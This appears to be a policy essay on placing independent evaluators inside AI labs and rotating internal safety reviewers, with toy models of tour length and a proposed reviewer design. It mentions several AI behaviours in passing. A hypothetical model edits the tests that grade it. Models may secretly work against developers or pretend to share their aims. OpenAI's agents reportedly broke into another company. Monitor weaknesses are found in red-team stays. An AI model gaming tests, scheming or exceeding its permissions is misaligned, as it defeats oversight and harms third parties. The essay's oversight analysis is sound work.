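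Any company could also leave the exercise without public notice until it had approved its disclosures. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies and that this had influenced its judgement calls, but it stood by its conclusions.

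METR was more open than most reviewers about the limits of its own candour. Its restraint is unlikely to come from long acquaintance with individual employees, because the assessment lasted only four weeks. METR wanted the companies to take part again, and a new METR team would have wanted the same.

In a separate exercise proposed by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public received a summary, so most of the researcher's METR colleagues could not check the work in detail. METR's *Updates* list a second three-week stay, reported in October, in which one person from METR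 and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring.

Three weeks was evidently long enough to find faults in one defined system, but too short to see whether the company fixed them all or introduced new ones.

### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. His first step was to embed independent evaluators in his own company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording does not require the auditor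 or evaluator to work inside the company.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in their talks with evaluators, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

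Anthropic distinguishes between new and established evaluators, giving an organisation more freedom the longer it has worked with the company. Tenure limits are based on the opposite idea, that a reviewer needs more watching as time passes. Anthropic's rule makes sense for protecting secrets, but it is awkward for independence because the evaluators with the most freedom to criticise would be those Anthropic had already found it could work with.

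### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

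Only METR has this level of access, the highest of three. At the lowest level, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks get whole teams, "rotating staff, and decades of examined process", and predicted that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Unlike METR, which can only publish, the OCC answers to the government and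 can punish a bank. It also has about 36 examiners per large bank.

Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR meets the financial requirements better than most. Its *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

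Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives no length for the stay and mentions no rotation or cooling-off rule, though the contract may contain one. If Anthropic and METR set a limit, they will have to decide what date to count from, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. That earlier work should shorten the team's familiarisation time. It also means that METR's relationship with Anthropic began before the six people arrived, and replacing all six would not end it.

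METR has walled the six-person team off from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it weakens the check that a home group normally provides. A regional supervisor at the NRC could read a resident inspector's notes and ask why she had dropped a question, but few people at METR outside the team could do the same.

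### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
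- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire is embedding researchers who study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make training safer.

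Goodfire is closer to a consultant than a reviewer, since its main audience is the team it works with. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an embedded reviewer's employer might be for sale to the company under review, she has a conflict of interest that limiting her time there would not remove.

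With the three-week stays included, the placements so far look like this:

| Host | Evaluators | Length | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by March 2026 | One person from METR | 3 weeks | A summary |
| OpenAI, by October 2026 | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | 3 weeks | METR's account of the exercise |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six from METR | | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
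| OpenAI, November 2026 | Six from Apollo Research | 4 months | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce | 6 weeks | No results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI from gossip and half-understood remarks, but it also removes much of the reason for placing evaluators among the staff.

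Employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an embedded evaluator may not tell her much. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues "are afraid to speak".

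All three dismissed researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says it has tried to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised embedded assessments. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, found the scope of METR's assessment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable as a first step. That seems fair if further work follows soon. The agreements with Transluce and METR mention such work, but METR's depends on agreeing a scope.

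### Are weeks or months enough?

The toy model of tour length can give a rough idea of what evaluators lose by leaving so early. Suppose that an evaluator starts at half strength and needs six months to learn a company's systems, the shortest estimate for a nuclear plant. Nobody has measured the figure for an AI company. If $F$ is the familiarisation time and the tour $T$ ends before it is over, her average effectiveness, ignoring the tiny loss of candour, is

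$$E(T) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T}{4F}$$

A stay of three weeks then scores about 0.53, six weeks 0.56 and four months 0.67. A full year takes her past the learning period and scores about 0.86, even after subtracting a year's loss of candour at the guessed rate. With these inputs, the best length of stay is just under three years. The placements at OpenAI are all short enough that another month would add far more to an evaluator's knowledge than it would take from her independence.

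The calculation undervalues narrow assignments. Someone testing one monitoring system can learn it in days, especially if she has tested a similar one elsewhere. Companies can therefore justify short stays to answer a single question, and METR itself favours repeated, periodic assessments across the industry. But judging whether a company keeps its safety promises as a deadline approaches requires being there at the time, and an evaluator on a six-week contract would be there for a deadline only by chance.

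AI models also change faster than nuclear plants. What an evaluator learns about one model may be out of date when its successor arrives a few months later, so she has to repeat part of her familiarisation even if she stays. This weakens the case for very long tours, because less useful experience is lost when she leaves. Her knowledge of the organisation, such as who can stop a release and which warnings managers tend to ignore, should last longer.

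An advantage of short stays is that evaluators bring a fresh view. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for using outside assessors. A second organisation could provide that protection on a short visit while a long-term team stays in place, as visiting colleagues seemed to do for FDA investigators.

### Who decides whether they come back

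Short contracts can also make evaluators less candid. METR's account of its pilot suggests that evaluators hold back mainly because they want to keep their access, and a shorter contract makes them think about the next one sooner. Transluce, for example, will finish its first six weeks while hoping for about eight more in early 2027, with broader access. Even if OpenAI makes no threats, Transluce can see that a harsh first report might put the second period at risk.

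Italian audit firms were stricter in their last permitted term, when they could not be reappointed. An AI company could create the same conditions by giving an evaluator one fixed term of, say, two years, with no renewal and no early termination except for a breach of security. The evaluator would have little to gain by pleasing the company, and a known successor would eventually read her files. This would work less well if the company picked the successor, because organisations that want the next term would have a reason to soften their public criticism of the company long before they arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

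Payment creates the same pressure. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Faculty directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Rotating Faculty's staff would not help, because each new person would still work for Accenture. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. This would reduce the pressure but limit the work to what donors will support.

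### Moving evaluators between rivals

An evaluator who has to move after a few years would most naturally go to another AI company, where most of her skills would still be useful. She could also compare the two companies, as American bank examiners can when they move between banks. But companies fear this move most, because they worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion in October included a ban on working inside two companies at once.

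According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the design of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it will consider sharing details when the stakes justify it. A company might share more with an evaluator who accepted a longer, exclusive posting and a cooling-off period before working with a rival. Secrets about AI models go out of date quickly, so a cooling-off period of a year might be enough.

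The cooling-off period would take people out of a small workforce. Six-person teams at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 evaluators at a time. If each evaluator served for two years and then had to stay out of all six companies for one, keeping every post filled would take 54 people. Evaluators could spend the year away testing models from outside or training newcomers, but their employers would still have to find and pay the extra 18.

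It is unclear how hard that would be. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, and METR alone has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and investigated incidents at each. Yet METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and successful hiring from leading doctoral programmes. Recruits may be easier to find than people who can judge the evidence. Anthropic wants evaluators who can tell when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, but researchers don't yet agree on how to do that. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing gets less accurate as systems become more complex. Six people who can do this well and stay for two or three years are probably more useful than a larger rotating group who can't.

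The shortage also affects any rule about the jobs evaluators can take next. AI companies need the same skills and can pay for them, so an evaluator may be reviewing her next employer. A one-year ban on joining the company, like the FDIC's for lead examiners, could discourage people from becoming evaluators. A milder rule, modelled on the one for former FAA inspectors, would let an AI company hire a former evaluator as long as she had no part in its dealings with evaluators for the first two years. She could still tell the company what evaluators were likely to look for, but her former colleagues would not have to negotiate with a friend.

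## Rotating AI safety staff between research teams and a central group

An AI company's safety staff can usually see things that outside evaluators have to negotiate for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that evaluators have received less than the employee-like access they were promised because companies have intellectual property to hide. But the company sets its safety staff's pay, usually gives them shares, and can move them to other work. How much rotation would help their independence depends on where they are placed and what they do there.

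### Where the labs put their safety staff

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI, left. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). One of the two, Jan Leike, complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

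In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Chen wrote in a memo that safety had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

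At the end of that month, the Financial Times reported, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe much the same arrangement, with separate leaders responsible for subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI says these leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The company had hired a Head of Preparedness only earlier that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. For embedded reviewers, this matters more than whether the team still formally exists, because a home group is useful partly for having someone who can compare what reviewers find in different teams.

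Anthropic has recently been moving staff from other work to safety. In August 2026 it said it was seconding 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. The word "seconding" implies that the product engineers will go back, but Anthropic published no return date with either announcement.

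Google DeepMind's April 2025 post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* describes two councils that sit above its research teams. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's principles. These councils are more like the Federal Reserve's rating committee than a resident inspector, and they depend on what others bring to them. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. That put them close to the work, but a safety researcher whose manager is building the product has no home group in the sense used here.

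None of the four companies is known to limit how long a safety researcher may work with one team.

### Building and judging

Most safety researchers don't need a limit on how long they stay with a team. Someone who spends four years with a training team inventing better ways to monitor its models gets better at it, and her friendships there probably help. Other people can test whether her methods work. The danger arises when she is asked to decide whether the monitoring is good enough for the team to go ahead.

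In practice the same people often do both the building and the judging. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, describes the jobs the three researchers held before the company dismissed them in October. They write that Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes out, and investigated why this had got worse in one class of OpenAI's models. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Writing a safety case is building, even when the writer is scrupulous, and is separate from judging whether the case is convincing.

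A tenure limit should depend on the task a staff member does, not on their job title. One workable test is whether the team has a reason to want a particular answer from that person. When a safety researcher builds a monitoring tool for a training team, both want the tool to work, so their interests mostly coincide. When the researcher assesses the team's new algorithm, the team wants to hear that it is safe whether or not it is. Anyone whose answer can delay the team's work, or change what senior managers hear about it, is a reviewer for that task.

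Anthropic's November plans include improving its safeguards and assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before building them into training. An engineer who left the pre-training team last month would understand a new pre-training algorithm better than almost anyone, but in assessing it she would be judging her friends' work and perhaps some of her own. She could start improving safeguards immediately, but she should wait before assessing anything from pre-training.

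### How Google lends out its reliability engineers

Software companies have long placed specialists in other teams for a limited time. Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running, and a chapter by Randall Bosetti in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes lending one of them to a team overloaded with operational work. The engineer spends the first weeks learning the service and identifying the sources of stress, then writes up an incident properly as an example for the team and explains the reasoning behind each change she suggests. She does not help to clear the backlog. At the end she writes a report on what changed and why, then remains available to review designs and monitors the team for a few months.

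Bosetti advises sending one engineer, because two don't necessarily achieve more and may make the team defensive. This is a reason for caution about placing reviewers in pairs.

Google also recommends a version of this to other companies. In a 2019 post on how to organise SRE teams, Google Cloud described an embedded model with roughly one SRE for each team of developers, for a limited time or a single project. The developers learn by working beside a specialist. Google Cloud listed two drawbacks, which are that practices diverge between teams and that embedded engineers see little of their peers. A home group with regular meetings and shared files would help with both.

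These engineers are mostly helpers, and Google ends their postings because the job is done or somebody else needs them, not to protect their independence. But SREs also judge other teams' work. Before an SRE team takes over running a service, it carries out a production readiness review, and it can refuse the service until the developers have fixed it. The reviewers have a strong reason to be candid, because they will have to get up at night if the service breaks. An AI safety reviewer who approves a badly monitored model faces no similar consequence. Her lenience may be discovered only after she has left, or never, so she needs stronger safeguards against being lenient than an SRE does.

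### A proposal

The design below is a proposal that combines practices that worked, or seemed likely to work, in other fields. Nobody has tested the combination in an AI company.

1. A home group employs all the reviewers, and its head reports to the chief executive or to a committee of the board. It decides pay and promotion without asking the teams under review.
2. Each research team has two reviewers. Each serves a tour of 18 months, and the two start eight months apart.
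3. A new reviewer works beside the one she replaces for the last two months of the old reviewer's tour.
4. Every reviewer keeps a handover file, which the research team can't edit.
5. Nobody reviews a team that she worked for in the past year, or goes back to review the same team until somebody else has completed a full tour in that post.
6. A permanent core stays in the home group, rates how serious each finding is, and remembers what each team has promised.
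7. If the home group wants a reviewer to stay beyond 18 months, somebody from outside it first reads her files and compares her findings with her partner's. She can then stay for one more year at most.

Of these rules, OpenAI's present structure fits the first least well. Glaese led alignment before her promotion, so she has as good a claim as anyone to take safety seriously. But she is now responsible for both research and safety, so when a finding would delay a training run, she has to weigh the two before anyone above her hears of it. Chen's aim of involving safety staff earlier makes sense for those who build safeguards. Reviewers can attend the same early meetings while reporting to someone else.

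The permanent core follows the arrangement that worked best in internal audit, where permanent supervisors limited the harm done by temporary staff. Internal audit's return-job problem also applies here, since many reviewers will hope to become researchers. Reviewers should not join a team they reviewed until a year after their tour ends.

The panel that studied the FAA after the Southwest case wanted long service to trigger a review before anyone moved, and Rule 7 borrows that idea. The rule gives a lab some flexibility when a reviewer is in the middle of important work, and the reviewer knows in advance that an outsider will see her files.

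#### What goes in the file

Suppose a reviewer on the reinforcement learning team notices in her fifth month that a model can pass some coding tasks by editing the tests that grade it. The team says this rarely happens. She goes through 200 attempts, finds it in two, and drops the matter. Her file should give the date, the version of the model, the 200 attempts and her reason for dropping it.

Eleven months later her successor arrives, repeats the check on a newer model and finds test-editing in 30 of 200 attempts. Because the file contains the earlier figures, everybody can see that the first decision was defensible and that the behaviour has become more common. If the file had said only "team consulted, no concern", nobody could have told whether the model had changed or the first reviewer had been lenient with her friends.

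New audit partners may lose their fresh view by shadowing their predecessors. To avoid this in a safety rotation, the successor should read the file alone and list her own concerns before the overlap with her predecessor starts.

### Sixteen reviewers and eight teams

Take a lab with eight research teams and 16 reviewers. In every tour, two months are spent doubled up, with two people in one post. The share of the reviewers' time that goes on overlap is therefore two months divided by the length of the tour:

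| Tour | Time spent on overlap | Posts that 16 people can keep filled | People needed to keep 16 posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| 18 months | 11% | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| 24 months | 8% | 14.7 | 17.5 |

With 18-month tours, the lab needs 18 people to keep two reviewers on every team. Each successor arrives two months before the old reviewer leaves, so each post changes hands every 16 months and the home group arranges one handover a month. The two reviewers' tours are staggered, so a team gets a new reviewer every eight months, and when one leaves, the other has been there for ten months. If both changed at once, the team would be left with two reviewers who had each been there for two months.

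A permanent core of four people, each following two teams, would bring the total to 22. The four should swap teams every few years, for the same reason that the FDIC's case managers could swap banks.

#### Why 18 months

The toy model of tour length balances the time a reviewer loses to learning against the candour she loses as she stays. Nobody has measured either effect in an AI company, so both inputs are assumptions. In the model, a new reviewer starts at half strength and reaches full strength after three months, since she already knows the company and much of the technology. Her candour falls by 10 points a year, over three times the rate guessed for resident inspectors, because she shares an employer, an office and often a social life with the people she reviews.

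The learning loss is then $L = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ years, and the best tour is

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.0625}{0.10}} = 1.12 \text{ years}$$

or about 13 months. This treats the overlap as free, as if a newcomer working beside her predecessor contributed as much as she would on her own. At the other extreme she contributes nothing until the old reviewer leaves. The lab then loses the whole two months, plus the little she still has to learn in the third, which makes $L$ about 0.174 years and the best tour 22 months. The truth must lie somewhere between these cases:

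| Tour | Average effectiveness if newcomers are useful during overlap | Average effectiveness if they add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.888 | 0.776 |
| 18 months | 0.883 | 0.809 |
| 24 months | 0.869 | 0.813 |

A tour of 18 months comes within half a point of the best in both columns. A 12-month tour does badly if the overlap is wasted, and a 24-month tour falls about two points short of the best if it isn't. The case for 18 months rests entirely on these differences, which depend on the guess about candour. If candour fell by only 3 points a year, the best tour would be about two years without a wasted overlap and nearly three and a half years with one.

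After a few years, a lab could replace the guesses with measurements. It would know how long newcomers took to produce findings that held up when rechecked, and it could compare what the two reviewers on a team reported at different points in their tours. Staggering the reviewers' tours makes this comparison easier because both are observing the same team in the same month.

### Are there enough experts?

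Twenty-two people who can judge frontier AI research are hard to find, and each of them could be building safeguards instead. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company has also said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Even a large group of reviewers will have to take a team's word for a test result if they can't get the computing time to repeat the test.

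Still, the same company found 150 product engineers for security in August and over 100 more people for safety in November. A large lab can evidently staff this kind of work when its leaders decide to. Engineers who have just come from training models would make good reviewers, as long as they don't review their former team in their first year.

Some expertise is too scarce for rotation to work. If only one person in the company can judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, she should belong to the permanent core and advise reviewers on several teams, as the OCC's lead experts do across banks. Outside specialists should check her work now and then.

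A smaller lab with eight reviewers could place one on each of eight teams or two on each of a few. Filling two posts on each of three teams takes just under seven people on 18-month tours, so eight would cover them with one to spare. The other five teams would get only visits. That seems better to me than one reviewer on every team, provided the three teams are the ones that train and release the most capable models. A lone reviewer has no fellow reviewer on the team to notice if she stops raising concerns, and each time she leaves, the only knowledge of the team's past reviews is in a file and a successor with two months' experience.

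### Secrets between projects

AI companies increasingly hide projects from their own staff. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it would introduce several levels of clearance and permissions tied to each person's role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. By November 2026 it had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. A reviewer who had rotated through three teams would know all three teams' secrets, which these measures are meant to prevent.

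Some of these problems are manageable. A staff member's access to a team's systems can end on the day she leaves, and her handover file can stay inside the restricted environment for her successor to read there. The home group should start the successor's clearance well before the overlap, or the successor will spend the overlap waiting for permissions. Carrying ideas between teams inside the company also does far less damage than an outside evaluator carrying them to a rival.

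For the most secret projects, the lab will probably want a small pool of cleared reviewers, say seven people for three projects. The reviewers could rotate among the three, but they would keep meeting the same few researchers, and over five or six years they might grow as close to those researchers as a single long-serving reviewer would. The only remedy I see is to bring in an outsider from time to time.

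Leaving reviewers out of secret projects would be worse. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change to the internal design of OpenAI's models that lets them think for longer before writing each piece of their reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but people reading the reasoning may learn less about what the models are doing. A reviewer who isn't cleared to know about the change would have to judge a model from its written reasoning, without knowing that the reasoning may have become a poorer guide.

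### Reviewers who own shares

If a safety reviewer and the researchers she oversees all hold shares in the company, they all lose money when her finding delays a product and the share price falls. Rotating her to another team doesn't change this, because she keeps her shares.

An employee with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have gained about $146,000 on paper on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares had begun trading on 19 November. They rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

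That rise is only weak evidence that investors reward caution and that shares would therefore do reviewers no harm. It was one day's price move in a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks. Investors may also have welcomed a postponement that the chief executive chose, but the price might have fallen if a reviewer's finding had forced the company to withdraw a model.

The lab could pay reviewers in cash or a diversified fund while they serve, and let them sell existing shares on a schedule fixed before the tour starts. Researchers at a fast-growing company may expect shares to be the best part of their pay, so a reviewer who gives them up will want a higher salary, and some will still refuse the job. A company unwilling to pay for this should admit that its reviewers share its financial interests. Anthropic already requires outside evaluators to have no stake in it, presumably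 to avoid this conflict of interest.

### When the team disappears first

An 18-month tour can outlast the team the reviewer is assigned to. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. Research teams also merge and split as models change, so a reviewer could easily go through two reorganisations in one tour.

For this reason the lab should assign reviewers to a body of work, such as the training of a particular series of models, and let them follow it from one team to the next. If the work splits, each of the two reviewers can take a part. A reviewer's tour continues as long as she reviews mostly the same people, because renaming the team doesn't change her friendships. Without that rule, a lab could restart her 18 months with every reorganisation. IESBA closed the same gap for audit partners by making their years cumulative. If the work ends,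 she closes her file and moves early, and the home group loses some of the benefit of the time she spent learning.

Protecting the home group itself is much harder. At OpenAI, the groups that a reviewer might have belonged to changed as well. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July merger as the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. A promised promotion does little to protect a reviewer if the group that promised it can be closed during her tour. The files also need an owner who will still be there in three years, which could be a board committee. The company could agree not to close the group or change whom it reports to without that committee's consent. This would slow a reorganisation but would not stop one that the board wanted.

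### Using a move to silence a critic

Managers can use a scheduled move as a respectable way to get rid of someone. The dismissals at OpenAI in October, though not rotations, show how little colleagues can learn from a company's explanation when someone who raised awkward concerns suddenly leaves.

OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with that person. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he says communicating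 with METR was his job. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three of the safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company denies firing them for speaking out and mentions a breach beyond what their letter describes. OpenAI may be right. Korbak and colleagues reply that policies were being written as people worked during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

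Neither outsiders nor most people at OpenAI can tell whether the company punished critics. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had done so would have strong reasons to deny it, so the denial can't reassure staff even if it is true. A transfer would be even more ambiguous, because the reviewer would keep her job and salary, nobody would go to the press, and her manager could say she was due for a change.

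Fixed dates remove much of the ambiguity. If every tour ends after 18 months, a reviewer who leaves in month 18 has not been punished, and everyone will notice if she leaves in month 11. The lab should allow an early move against her wishes only if:

- the home group gives her its reasons in writing, and she can reply;
- a member of the board committee who has no role in research agrees;
- her open findings pass to her partner on the team, who decides with the permanent core what happens to them.

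The third condition gives the team much less to gain from removing her. Fixed dates make a quieter tactic easier, in which the team stalls on a finding until the reviewer's time is up. The condition guards against this too, because her partner will still be there for months.

A suspected leak needs faster treatment. No company will leave a person it suspects with access to its model designs while a committee meets, nor should it have to. The home group could suspend her access the same day and keep her employed until the committee has seen the evidence. At OpenAI this might have led to the same three dismissals, but someone outside management would have read the case first, and there would have been time for a handover. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak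 had been METR's technical contact.

Reviewers also need to know in advance what they may tell outsiders. The letter asks OpenAI to explain how employees may work with external safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". For embedded reviewers, the home group could write a short list of permitted contacts, channels and subjects, and name one person who can approve an exception within a day. The list would protect both the reviewers and the company's secrets, because honest reviewers could no longer break a rule by guessing wrong.

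These measures would not stop a chief executive determined to remove a critic and backed by a compliant board, but they would leave a record. Once a year the committee could list every reviewer who left early and note whether she had a serious finding open at the time. With about 12 handovers a year, the list would be short enough for committee members to speak to everyone on it.
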